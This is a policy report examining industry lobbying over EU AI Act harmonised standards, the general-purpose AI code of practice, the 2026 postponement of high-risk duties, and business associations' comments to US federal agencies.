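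If the expert's account is right, companies tried to weaken a safety requirement and failed. The account is limited evidence of their intent, because it comes from one unnamed participant and Corporate Europe Observatory cites no letter in which a company or association made the request. The companies may also have had an innocent motive, since a company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 worldwide would save money if Europe accepted it. But the Commission's verdict on the text does not depend on motive. Measured against Article 17, using ISO/IEC 42001 would have weakened the requirement.

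The definition of risk also caused trouble in the separate standard on risk management. According to ETUC's newsletter, the early 2026 draft covered risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and explicitly considered vulnerable people. Here too, the European text followed the Act rather than the international definition.

JTC 21 still draws much of its material from international texts. Corporate Europe Observatory analysed a progress chart that the committee's then chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, published in autumn 2024. More than a third of the standards under development had a high or very high similarity to international ones. The chart listed an editor for seven of those international standards, and six of the editors worked for companies.

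The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that some international standards may suit Europe, partly because European experts helped to write them. Still, one concern is that international standards contain many recommendations and few requirements, and only requirements help a company earn the presumption of conformity. The expert who described the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 blamed this on lobbying by technology companies, which want to avoid the expense of meeting requirements.

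### What the Commission found in the drafts

In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft AI standards, using a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC for assessing harmonised standards. The checklist covers whether a requirement is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, whether tests are reproducible, and whether the requirements concern the product and its properties rather than the company's competence or resources.

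That last criterion addresses a common complaint about standards for managing AI. Hallensleben said that standards bodies tend to prescribe processes more than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. Shrishak gave the example of a company that takes every prescribed step to detect and correct bias in its data and still sells a harmful system.

The officials found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, what each standard covered, and how the standards fitted together. Later in 2025 they reviewed the cybersecurity draft and listed improvements it needed before it could become a harmonised standard. In response, the drafting team rewrote it comprehensively.

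Vague drafts would suit companies that want to avoid enforceable duties. Hallensleben told Corporate Europe Observatory that many stakeholders prefer standards on best practice to enforceable requirements, and that global companies want European standards to stay close to international ones. But texts also tend to become less exact when experts from more than twenty countries must agree on them, few engineers had ever tried to turn fundamental rights into test procedures, and the drafts were unfinished. The Commission listed the defects in its account to the Ombudsman but did not attribute them to any group.

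The working group on operational aspects set aside contributions towards a catalogue of AI risks so that it could finish the risk management standard sooner. It planned to take them up as a separate project in 2026. A list of specific hazards could have helped inspectors check whether a company had looked for the right ones. Nothing in ETUC's account of the decision suggests pressure from companies.

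An outsider would find little in the public record to help trace a particular clause to a particular company. CEN and CENELEC restrict working documents to the bodies that take part, so drafts, comments and minutes stay private until the enquiry. Even then, access can cost money. DIN (2026) priced the German edition of the draft risk management standard from €173.40. Anyone who buys both the enquiry draft and the published standard can compare the duties in each, but would still need the comments to learn who asked for each change.

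### Why the standards are late

The Commission wanted the standards in 2025, but none of the main ones was ready in time. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems that the standards support, so anyone who slowed the standards also helped to delay those duties, intentionally or not.

Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees said that the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some thought that large technology companies were stalling on purpose to keep the work at the international level.

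Later events do not fit this theory well. The quality management standard was the first of the requested standards to reach public enquiry, in late 2025, and the first to appear in final form. The dispute delayed it by a year, but that cannot explain why the other standards are even later.

The timing also makes deliberate delay less likely. When companies were arguing over ISO/IEC 42001, the Act's high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026 whether or not standards existed. Companies without a standard would have had to prove compliance some other way. The Commission did not propose tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support until November 2025. Before then, stalling made sense for a company only if it expected a postponement or valued the international standard enough to accept the risk.

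There is better evidence for other causes of the delays. Commission officials told JTC 21's plenary meeting in November 2025 that a shortage of technical expertise largely explained them. The subject was also new, and the legal requirements changed during the work because the Commission made its first standardisation request before the Act was final. The Commission reviewed drafts and sent them back for more work, which took time but should have made the texts stricter and clearer. Participants also filed many objections, including more than 400 requests for reconsideration on risk management alone.

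The shortage of experts may also increase industry's influence. If only a handful of people write each standard, employers that can spare skilled staff for months have more control over the text, and large technology companies can do this more easily than consumer groups or small firms. The Commission's explanation for the delay and Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint about influence could therefore both be right.

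In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted a measure that their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary. If a draft passes its public enquiry, it skips the Formal Vote, and JTC 21 deals with the comments in the next version of the standard. This saves time but disadvantages people who rely on the enquiry. Companies with staff in the working groups can get their changes into the draft beforehand. If a consumer group first sees the text at enquiry, its comments may affect only a later edition, after companies have begun to follow the first. The same applies to a small company outside the committee, so the measure favours insiders over outsiders more than it favours business over the public.

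National bodies could still reject a draft, and they did so at the first opportunity. The enquiry on the quality management draft closed in January 2026 with 1,288 comments. Too few national bodies voted in favour, and they represented too small a population, so the draft did not qualify for the shortcut. The working group scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to consider disputed comments. ETUC's newsletter does not break down or explain the votes, so national bodies may have found the draft too strict, too weak or unclear.

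By July 2026 the standard had appeared as EN 18286:2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status list from Luxembourg's official quality portal. It was the only one of the main requested standards in final form. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft:

| Standard | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Failed its enquiry in January 2026; published by July 2026 |
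| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Working group finished its draft in December 2025; German edition dated June 2026, since withdrawn; in development in July |
| prEN 18229 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | Sent to the Commission in early 2026; split into three parts by July; in development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Rewritten after the Commission's review in late 2025; in development in July |
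| prEN 18283 | Bias | Due to reach the Commission by 15 June 2026; in development in July |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Due to reach the Commission by 15 June 2026; in development in July |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Editorial team restarted in late 2025; in development in July |

DIN's catalogue lists no reason for the withdrawal of its edition of the risk management draft, which may be routine. In February, part 2 of prEN 18229 covered accuracy and robustness, but in the July list it covers transparency. EN 18286 will not carry the presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it, even after publication.

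### The Ombudsman's inquiry

On 16 July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory took its objections to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions (case 1974/2025/MIK). It asked the Commission to make experts' affiliations public, have consultants disclose their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It proposed the rules for the Commission's own expert groups as a model.

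Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice gave the complaint its legal basis. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court held that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring". In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest requires access to them. The Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory in January 2025 that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produce or how they produce it. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found that position hard to reconcile with the case law. She opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 with 13 questions about how the Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability.

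In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the process and assess the result, but said it could not interfere with the technical content. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it, so the right of access to the law does not extend to drafts, minutes or lists of participants. It added that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

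The Commission rejected the expert-group rules because they require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that build AI systems. That is a strong reason not to adopt the rules in full, but a weak reason not to publish affiliations, since a Microsoft engineer could sit on the committee and be publicly listed as one. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

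Anjinho wrote again on 30 April 2026. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work and what it had done to widen participation. She still wanted to know what legal means it had to make the standards bodies more open. She noted that the Court of Justice had ruled on finished standards but had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

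She closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviews the substance of their standards, and is working to increase civil society's role. She encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

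The Ombudsman's decision supports the Commission's claim that its review is a real check, as does the rejection of ISO/IEC 42001. But it does not resolve the dispute over industry influence. The Ombudsman supervises EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, so she was judging only the Commission's conduct. A committee could have an industry majority or write a weak draft without any maladministration by the Commission.

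### A new standardisation regulation

A 2012 regulation provides for the funding of the four stakeholder organisations, gives the Commission the power to assess standards and sets the reporting duties of CEN and CENELEC. By early October 2026 the Commission had proposed a replacement. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a Brussels organisation that promotes open technology. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the text, and could use it to require the standards bodies to disclose who employs their experts.

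## What did business federations win in the EU AI Act, its code of practice and the 2026 delay?

While JTC 21 drafted standards to support the AI Act, business federations lobbied on the Act itself from 2021 to 2024, on the code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2024 and 2025, and then for the postponement that came in 2026. The postponement was their clearest gain. They won far fewer of the changes they wanted to the duties themselves, and a few large companies had better access to the drafting of the code than any federation did.

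### The AI Act, 2021 to 2024

The baseline is the Commission's proposal of April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each adopted their own version, and negotiators from the three institutions then settled the final text in closed meetings called trilogues.

Under the proposal, every AI system intended for a listed use, such as screening job applicants, would have counted as high-risk. The final Act exempts those that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do preparatory work for a human decision. The developer judges whether the exemption applies, but must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Systems that profile people cannot be exempt.

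The exemption diluted the proposal by narrowing the high-risk category and letting developers decide first whether it applied to them, although the records give authorities a way to check. In *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a Corporate Europe Observatory report, Schyns (2023) used documents released under freedom-of-information rules and about a dozen interviews. She found that technology companies, particularly from the United States, had sought lighter requirements for high-risk systems and a narrower scope for the law. However, the Council added an exemption to its version in December 2022, and Parliament added a different one in June 2023. Both had their own reasons to avoid regulating trivial software, so the exemption is weak evidence of any particular lobby's influence.

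The other dispute concerned general-purpose AI, meaning models usable for many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Commission's proposal gave their developers no specific duties. According to Council minutes that Schyns obtained, the Commission had thought defining such models unnecessary "as only high-risk use is regulated". In 2022 the French presidency of the Council proposed duties that were lighter than those for high-risk systems and relied on developers' internal checks. Some governments welcomed the idea, and others wanted general-purpose AI left out of the Act.

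Google told the Commission that general-purpose AI systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that their developers would find the Act's rules on data, human oversight and transparency difficult or impossible to meet. It wanted the companies that adapt a model for a high-risk task to be responsible for compliance. Microsoft wrote to the next Council presidency that the Act did not need a section on general-purpose AI.

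In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models, and DigitalEurope publicly backed limiting developers' duties to transparency. That position is awkward for a federation whose members include both developers and deployers.

Negotiators reached a deal that December. The Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

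Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl argue in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that the negotiators severely watered down most of the binding obligations on general-purpose AI. The Act is weaker than Parliament's version, which would have made all developers of such models assess and reduce risks, but stronger than the Commission's proposal, which had no such duties. Google and Microsoft argued unsuccessfully for leaving these models out. Schyns's documents come mostly from individual companies, so they are better evidence of what Google and Microsoft wanted than of what federations achieved.

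### A code written with the companies it covers

The Act briefly states the duties for general-purpose models and provides for a code of practice to explain how developers can meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show compliance some other way. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS, notes that the code does not carry the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. The Commission had not requested any standards for these models by October 2026, so the code is the main practical guide.

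Thirteen independent experts wrote the code of practice, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* (2025). They chaired four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and companies' internal governance. Nearly 1,000 participants from industry, civil society and academia took part, according to Nemitz and Oueslati's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025). The experts released drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 and took comments on each. The final text was due in May 2025 and appeared on 10 July.

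Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl based their account of this process on interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. The Commission's AI Office, which ran the process, approved nearly 400 organisations to take part. It also invited model developers to separate workshops with the chairs. Fifteen of the reported invitees, nearly half, were US companies. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend, and sources said they never received the promised minutes.

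At the larger meetings, participants had to submit questions beforehand through an online tool and vote for the ones they liked. Officials usually considered the ten most popular. According to Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, participants could react to speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop after the third draft. Van der Geest said officials told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

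In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers, which was true by number of participants. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society. The experts also had a practical reason to meet developers separately, because only developers knew which tests they could run on their models.

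The restricted group included representatives of European corporations and small firms. A large developer therefore had more direct access to the drafters in this case than a federation representing thousands of businesses.

### What changed between the drafts

The second draft is the baseline for the changes that Corporate Europe Observatory describes:

| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 |
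|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | One of several other risks "for potential consideration" |
| Datasets from third parties | Carry out copyright checks | Make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information |
| Copyright-infringing use of a model | Prohibited | Make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output |

All three changes weakened the draft. The third draft required developers to examine the risk of discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". Van der Geest objected that developers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable.

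The evidence of influence is strongest for discrimination. In papers sent to national governments before the change, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for discrimination to become an optional risk. The change closely matched their request.

The drafters also had a legal reason to make it. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and a small, simple model can discriminate too. But the Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination when it describes systemic risks, so the drafters could have defended either choice. The newspaper Dawn reported in July 2025 that EU officials rejected claims that industry pressure had watered down the code.

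Under the final code, signatories with the most capable models must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not on this list, although signatories must consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks. The lobbying that Corporate Europe Observatory documents therefore narrowed the list but kept the duties on the most extreme dangers.

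Someone at a non-profit working on AI governance told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted external evaluation and risk mitigation, but far less than it resisted the copyright measures. BusinessEurope, in a document submitted to a Swedish ministry, called copyright the "make or break" chapter. That chapter survived with five measures, according to EPRS (2025), including one that requires developers to respect website owners' reservations of rights when collecting data. Federations also took an interest in the safety chapter. In *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, the German industry federation BDI later asked the Commission to revise the code's thresholds for systemic risk.

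The US government pushed in the same direction. Its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter against the code, Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The drafters also needed companies to sign. One civil society participant said the code would be "a joke" without them, so the drafters would concede enough to get their signatures.

The two campaign groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office. Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies handled communications, prepared meetings and, according to insiders, reviewed or summarised written comments. Wavestone was a partner of Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and the Centre had Apple, Google and Meta among its corporate members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest.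 Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman. The ties could have biased how the consultants summarised comments, but Corporate Europe Observatory did not identify a clause that the consultants changed.

A day after the code of practice was published, Meta, Google and OpenAI had not yet decided whether to sign it, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models* (2025). Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral AI then signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied to all of these companies since 2 August 2025, whether or not they signed.

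### The letters for a pause

By the time the experts finished the code, federations were asking to delay the rest of the Act. On 4 June 2025, DigitalEurope proposed in *Digital simplification package* that each high-risk requirement should not apply until twelve months after the relevant harmonised standard appeared. Later that month CCIA Europe also called for a pause.

On 3 July the chief executives of nearly 50 large European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop" for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The title of Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* (2025) indicates that the Commission refused a general grace period at that stage. The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule a month later.

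Federations continued lobbying during the autumn. BDI asked for at least 24 more months for all high-risk systems and wanted the start date of the duties tied to the standards. The European AI Forum (EAIF, 2025) argued on 14 October that start-ups and small firms could not adopt the standards in the few months they would have before August 2026.

The European Commission changed its position on 19 November 2025, when its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed linking the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support. The duties would start by December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, but the Commission could start them earlier once it judged that companies had enough support.

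DigitalEurope wanted more than this. In its position paper of 16 February 2026, *AI omnibus*, it asked legislators to pass the delay separately and quickly, then spend longer on changes to the duties, because it feared the approaching deadline would force them to accept a modest reform. DigitalEurope also published a joint industry letter, dated 12 March, complaining that makers of machinery, medical devices and radio equipment faced two or even three layers of regulation.

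That complaint nearly held up agreement on the delay. Negotiators missed an expected deal in late April because they disagreed over regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They settled soon afterwards, and the European Parliament (2026) adopted the text on 16 June. The Council gave final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

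### What the federations got and what legislators refused

DigitalEurope's February paper is a useful list of requests because the federation published it under its own name, four months before the final votes. Setting it beside the Commission's proposal and the final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the following picture:

| Subject | DigitalEurope's request | Commission's proposal | Final law |
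|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk dates | Fixed dates of December 2027 and August 2028 | The same dates as a limit, with a possible earlier start | Fixed dates of December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Regulated products | Apply AI requirements through sector laws for all products | Keep products under the Act, with simpler procedures | Moves machinery to its sector law; others stay |
| Registration | Abolish it for all systems | Abolish it for systems that use the exemption from high-risk status | Keeps it, with a shorter form for exempted systems |
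| Staff training in AI | Keep the duty flexible and delay its enforcement | Replace companies' duty with one on governments and the Commission | Keeps a softer duty on companies, with no delay |
| Marking AI-generated content | 12 months' grace for developers and deployers | Six months for developers of existing systems | Four months for developers of existing systems |

In June 2025, DigitalEurope wanted the deadlines to depend on when standards were published, with no final date. Under that formula, a standard published in October 2027 would have delayed the duties it covered until October 2028. In February it asked for fixed dates instead. Under the law, stand-alone systems must comply from 2 December 2027 even if standards are still missing. DigitalEurope therefore got the fixed dates it asked for in February, but not the open-ended delay it had wanted in June 2025.

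The final delays were also shorter than the two years that the chief executives and BDI wanted, at sixteen months for stand-alone systems and twelve months for AI in regulated products.

Parliament and the Council chose stricter rules on registration, staff training and content marking than the Commission had proposed. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. The Commission would have freed companies from this general duty altogether.

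Legislators refused several other requests. DigitalEurope wanted to replace the Act's assessments of effects on fundamental rights with the data-protection assessments companies already carry out. The law keeps both but lets a deployer reuse relevant parts of the data-protection assessment. It also keeps three provisions that DigitalEurope wanted deleted: the CE mark on high-risk AI, the power of national authorities to act against compliant systems that still pose a risk, and the Commission's power to write common specifications. DigitalEurope also asked legislators to make the AI Office independent of the Commission. Instead, the law strengthens the Office's powers over AI systems built on a company's own general-purpose model, including the power to impose fines.

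Industry made a real gain on machinery, because the Act's detailed requirements will no longer apply directly to AI in machines. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The legislators intended the protection to stay consistent with the Act, but whether the change weakens the duties depends on what the Commission writes. For medical devices, radio equipment and other products still under the Act, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where it can limit duties because sector law already protects people equally well.

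The law also narrows the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a product is high-risk. Software used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer qualifies unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Commission had proposed no new definition, but DigitalEurope had asked in June 2025 for clarification that only safety components in the strict sense count. The change makes the high-risk category smaller but keeps the test that matters most for preventing injury.

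Some changes went against industry's wish for lighter rules. The law adds the ban on non-consensual sexual imagery and tightens duties on suppliers. If another company turns a developer's AI system into a high-risk one, the original developer must provide technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out such use. Authorities can now fine developers that fail to cooperate. These supplier rules help companies that build on other firms' models, and DigitalEurope's members include such companies too.

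Industry called the EU's wider simplification drive too slow, while digital-rights groups said it went too far, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), who considers the AI Act too demanding, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. The finance industry association AFME had argued in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that delaying the high-risk deadline should be the highest priority. Banks welcomed the extra time, Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, but from August 2026 they still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot.

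### How much of the delay did lobbying cause?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued in January 2026 that the Omnibus was largely the result of lobbying by big technology companies and their associations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*. The order of events is consistent with their claim. Federations asked for duties to be linked to standards, the Commission refused a pause in July 2025, and in November it proposed such a link.

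Missing standards are the main alternative explanation for the delay. The standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then a new one in August, according to EPRS. The law also cites the lateness of many national governments in setting up the authorities that would enforce the Act. The Commission would have faced these problems even if no federation had written to it.

But the late standards do not fully explain why the Commission changed its mind between July and November. In June, DigitalEurope had published estimates from JTC 21 that the first standards might not be ready before mid-2026, and the Commission presumably knew this when it turned down the chief executives. The missed August deadline made the problem harder to deny, but the Commission also heard from business during those months. Between mid-September and mid-October it received 513 responses to a call for evidence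 on its digital simplification plans. It consulted small firms through a separate panel and held many private meetings with stakeholders.

Federations were asking for something that fitted the Commission's existing plans and that the US government also wanted. The Commission had announced a programme to reduce regulatory burdens in early 2025. At the Paris AI summit that February, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, promised to implement the AI Act in an "innovation-friendly" way. In its April letter, the US government sought a pause in the Act as well as changes to the code.

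The missing standards probably made some delay attractive to officials, and federations probably helped determine its form. They proposed linking the delay to the standards. The Commission's text included this link, but Parliament and the Council removed it. The available evidence does not show that the EU would have kept the August 2026 date without the lobbying.

The Commission also did little to measure how a delay would harm the public. It estimated that the whole proposal would save €297 million to €433 million, but it carried out no impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. It expected no effect on fundamental rights because the proposal did not change the Act's scope or substantive requirements. In reasoning this way, it overlooked people who encounter a high-risk system before the duties start.

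### Can companies comply without standards?

DigitalEurope argued in February 2026 that without standards, guidance and working authorities, "compliance is not realistically possible". The Act's requirements are general, so a company that guesses at the details may have to redo its tests when the standard appears, or may find that an inspector disagrees. Small firms have fewer lawyers and engineers to deal with this. EAIF cited studies finding that companies need at least twelve months to implement the standards.

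The argument is strongest for products that need approval from an outside assessor. In June 2025 DigitalEurope cited an estimate that only about 20 of the 44 bodies that certify medical devices planned to seek authorisation under the AI Act. A manufacturer that cannot find an authorised assessor cannot sell its product, however safe it is. The 2026 law partly addresses this by letting existing assessors check AI in products for another 18 months under certain conditions.

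For most stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, the developer carries out the assessment itself. DigitalEurope acknowledged in a footnote to its June 2025 paper that companies can demonstrate compliance without harmonised standards, though at greater cost. Missing standards also make compliance less certain, but a developer can keep logs, test for bias and assign someone to oversee the system before JTC 21 finishes them.

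The Commission could also fill the gap by writing common specifications. DigitalEurope wanted to abolish this power because it thought a parallel route would discourage companies from investing in harmonised standards. If legislators had accepted both of its June 2025 requests, the duties would not have applied until the standards were ready, however late that was, and the Commission would have had no substitute. Companies with staff on the standards committees could then have postponed their own legal duties by working slowly. Nothing suggests that DigitalEurope intended this, but the risk is a good reason to set fixed dates.

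The delay will also have effects after it ends, because it gives companies more time to launch systems that qualify for an exemption. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its developer significantly changes the design. A company that first sells a CV-sorting tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 must meet them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, and developers who frequently redesign their software will lose the exemption sooner.

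According to the law's preamble, the exemption covers further copies of the same type and model. DigitalEurope wanted this rule in the binding articles, where courts and authorities would have had less room to interpret it differently, but legislators left it in the preamble.

The argument about missing standards may return before the new dates. If companies need twelve months to implement a standard, the standards for stand-alone systems had to appear by 2 December 2026. According to EPRS, only the quality management standard had appeared by October.

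## What do associations tell US federal agencies, and what evidence do they bring?

US federal agencies usually give business associations a list of questions, rather than a legal text like the one European federations argued over. An agency that has not decided what to do about AI publishes these questions in a request for information and collects the answers. It may then write a report, a plan or guidance, or do nothing.

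### Why agencies ask questions more often than they propose rules

When an agency proposes a rule, it publishes the text it intends to adopt and must respond to significant comments. A request for information contains no proposed rule, so the agency doesn't have to respond to comments, and researchers have no draft to use as a baseline. They can only compare what an association asked for with what the government later published.

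Agencies mostly issue requests for information because Congress has given them few AI duties to turn into rules. In June 2026, Durbin (2026) was still asking a House subcommittee, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, for a national AI framework. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, according to the House Science Committee's hearing briefing, *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026). The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) coordinates policy and does not regulate companies. In April 2025 it asked for comments to help rewrite a plan for federal AI research, as NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* explains.

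### What commenters cite

For a study released in November 2026, Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, for eight terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "frontier model". They kept 40 dockets (public files on individual proposed rules or requests) from 10 agencies. Each docket had to focus closely on AI and to have led to a government response, such as guidance or a report.

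The search produced 13,698 comments. The team removed comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, along with near-identical letters from mass campaigns and supplementary attachments, leaving 2,664. A language model then extracted the citations from each comment, and the team checked its output against documents they had annotated by hand. It scored between 0.81 and 0.86, where 1 means it found every citation and invented none.

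Tran and colleagues sorted commenters into six types: businesses, trade associations and coalitions, civil society organisations, universities, government bodies, and individuals. They used official US industry codes, which a second language model looked up for each organisation. The model got 84 of 100 test cases right, so some associations may be in the wrong group. The team kept only the model's high-confidence answers and classified 54 other organisations by hand. Of the 26,540 citations, 54 per cent were to websites, 20 per cent to research articles, 19 per cent to government documents and 6 per cent to legal sources.

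Longer comments contain more citations, some organisations cite heavily in everything they write, and some agencies ask questions that call for more sources. To separate these effects from the type of commenter, the team used a negative binomial regression, a method for counts in which a few cases are far larger than the rest. In simplified form, the model is:

log(expected citations) = constant + commenter type + 1.261 × log(word count) + organisation effect + docket effect

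Businesses are the reference group, so their commenter-type term is zero. For trade associations and coalitions it is 0.510, and e^0.510 is about 1.67. Where a business cites six sources, an association writing at the same length would therefore cite about ten. The team ran a similar model for each kind of source, with these results for three groups:

| Citations relative to businesses (businesses = 1) | Associations and coalitions | Civil society organisations | Universities |
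|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 1.67 | 2.32 | 2.40 |
| Legal sources | 3.33 | 2.20 | 1.19 (could be chance) |
| Government documents | 2.29 | 2.04 | 1.59 (could be chance) |
| Websites | 1.73 | 2.55 | 1.52 (could be chance) |
| Research articles | 1.13 (could be chance) | 3.39 | 8.16 |

The estimate for research articles is imprecise, and associations may cite anywhere from about a quarter fewer than businesses to three-quarters more. The figure for legal sources looks large partly because businesses cite so few of them. Even associations cited about nine websites for every legal source.

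Tran and colleagues suggest that this pattern reflects a "division of labor" in which companies submit comments based on informal sources and their own experience, while their associations address regulators in the legal and governmental terms that agencies use. This is plausible, since an association comments on many dockets and can spread the cost of lawyers across its members. But the researchers did not match associations to their members or look for coordination between them. Associations may cite more law because they employ more lawyers. One test would be whether companies cite less law when their association is also commenting.

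A larger limit for judging influence is that the study did not record what commenters asked for, how they used a citation, or whether they got what they wanted. An association that cites a consumer protection law to narrow it counts the same as a consumer group that cites the law to defend it. Many of the dockets never led to a rule, so the team had no outcome to measure. They also chose only dockets that produced some government response. The regression by source type lists 26 dockets rather than 40, perhaps because some had no comments left after filtering.

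### Who answers

Business associations sent 9 of the 326 comments on a February 2024 request from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, according to Aaronson and Moreno's *Lost in Translation* (2025). The request concerned open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Individuals sent 241 comments, firms 30, universities and think tanks 25, and non-profits 17. Associations therefore sent under 3 per cent of all comments, though about 11 per cent of those that did not come from individuals.

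The proportion was higher in Australia, where associations wrote 30 of the 447 published responses to a 2023 discussion paper on responsible AI. Both figures understate how many companies the associations spoke for, since one letter may represent thousands of members. They may also overstate how many companies hold a view, because large members often send their own letters.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that officials in the United States, Australia and Colombia were not very responsive to the comments they received. They focus on ordinary citizens and did not test whether officials were more responsive to associations. Associations have other ways to reach officials, so a weak response to a written comment matters less to them than to people without other access.

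### The AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked what should go into President Trump's AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000 comments. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reported that the respondents included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, universities, civil society groups and Business Roundtable. The trade publication GovTech reported that commenters generally wanted the plan to put risk management and human rights first.

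Business associations asked for light regulation of AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) wrote on 14 March that existing law already covers many uses of AI and that broad new rules could do harm. It pointed to its own AI commission's 2023 proposal to list existing laws, find the gaps and fill them according to risk. Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives, asked for voluntary standards built on NIST's risk framework and for federal legislation that preempts state laws. It wanted any regulation to address real-world threats rather than "conjectural harm", and asked officials to avoid burdensome reporting requirements.

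The plan appeared on 23 July. Richards (2025), writing for the Chamber, said it reflected many of the core principles in the March submission. Among its measures, he listed a new request for information on federal rules that hinder AI, a review of such rules aimed at repealing them, and a review of Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigations and orders. The plan also directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when making federal funding decisions.

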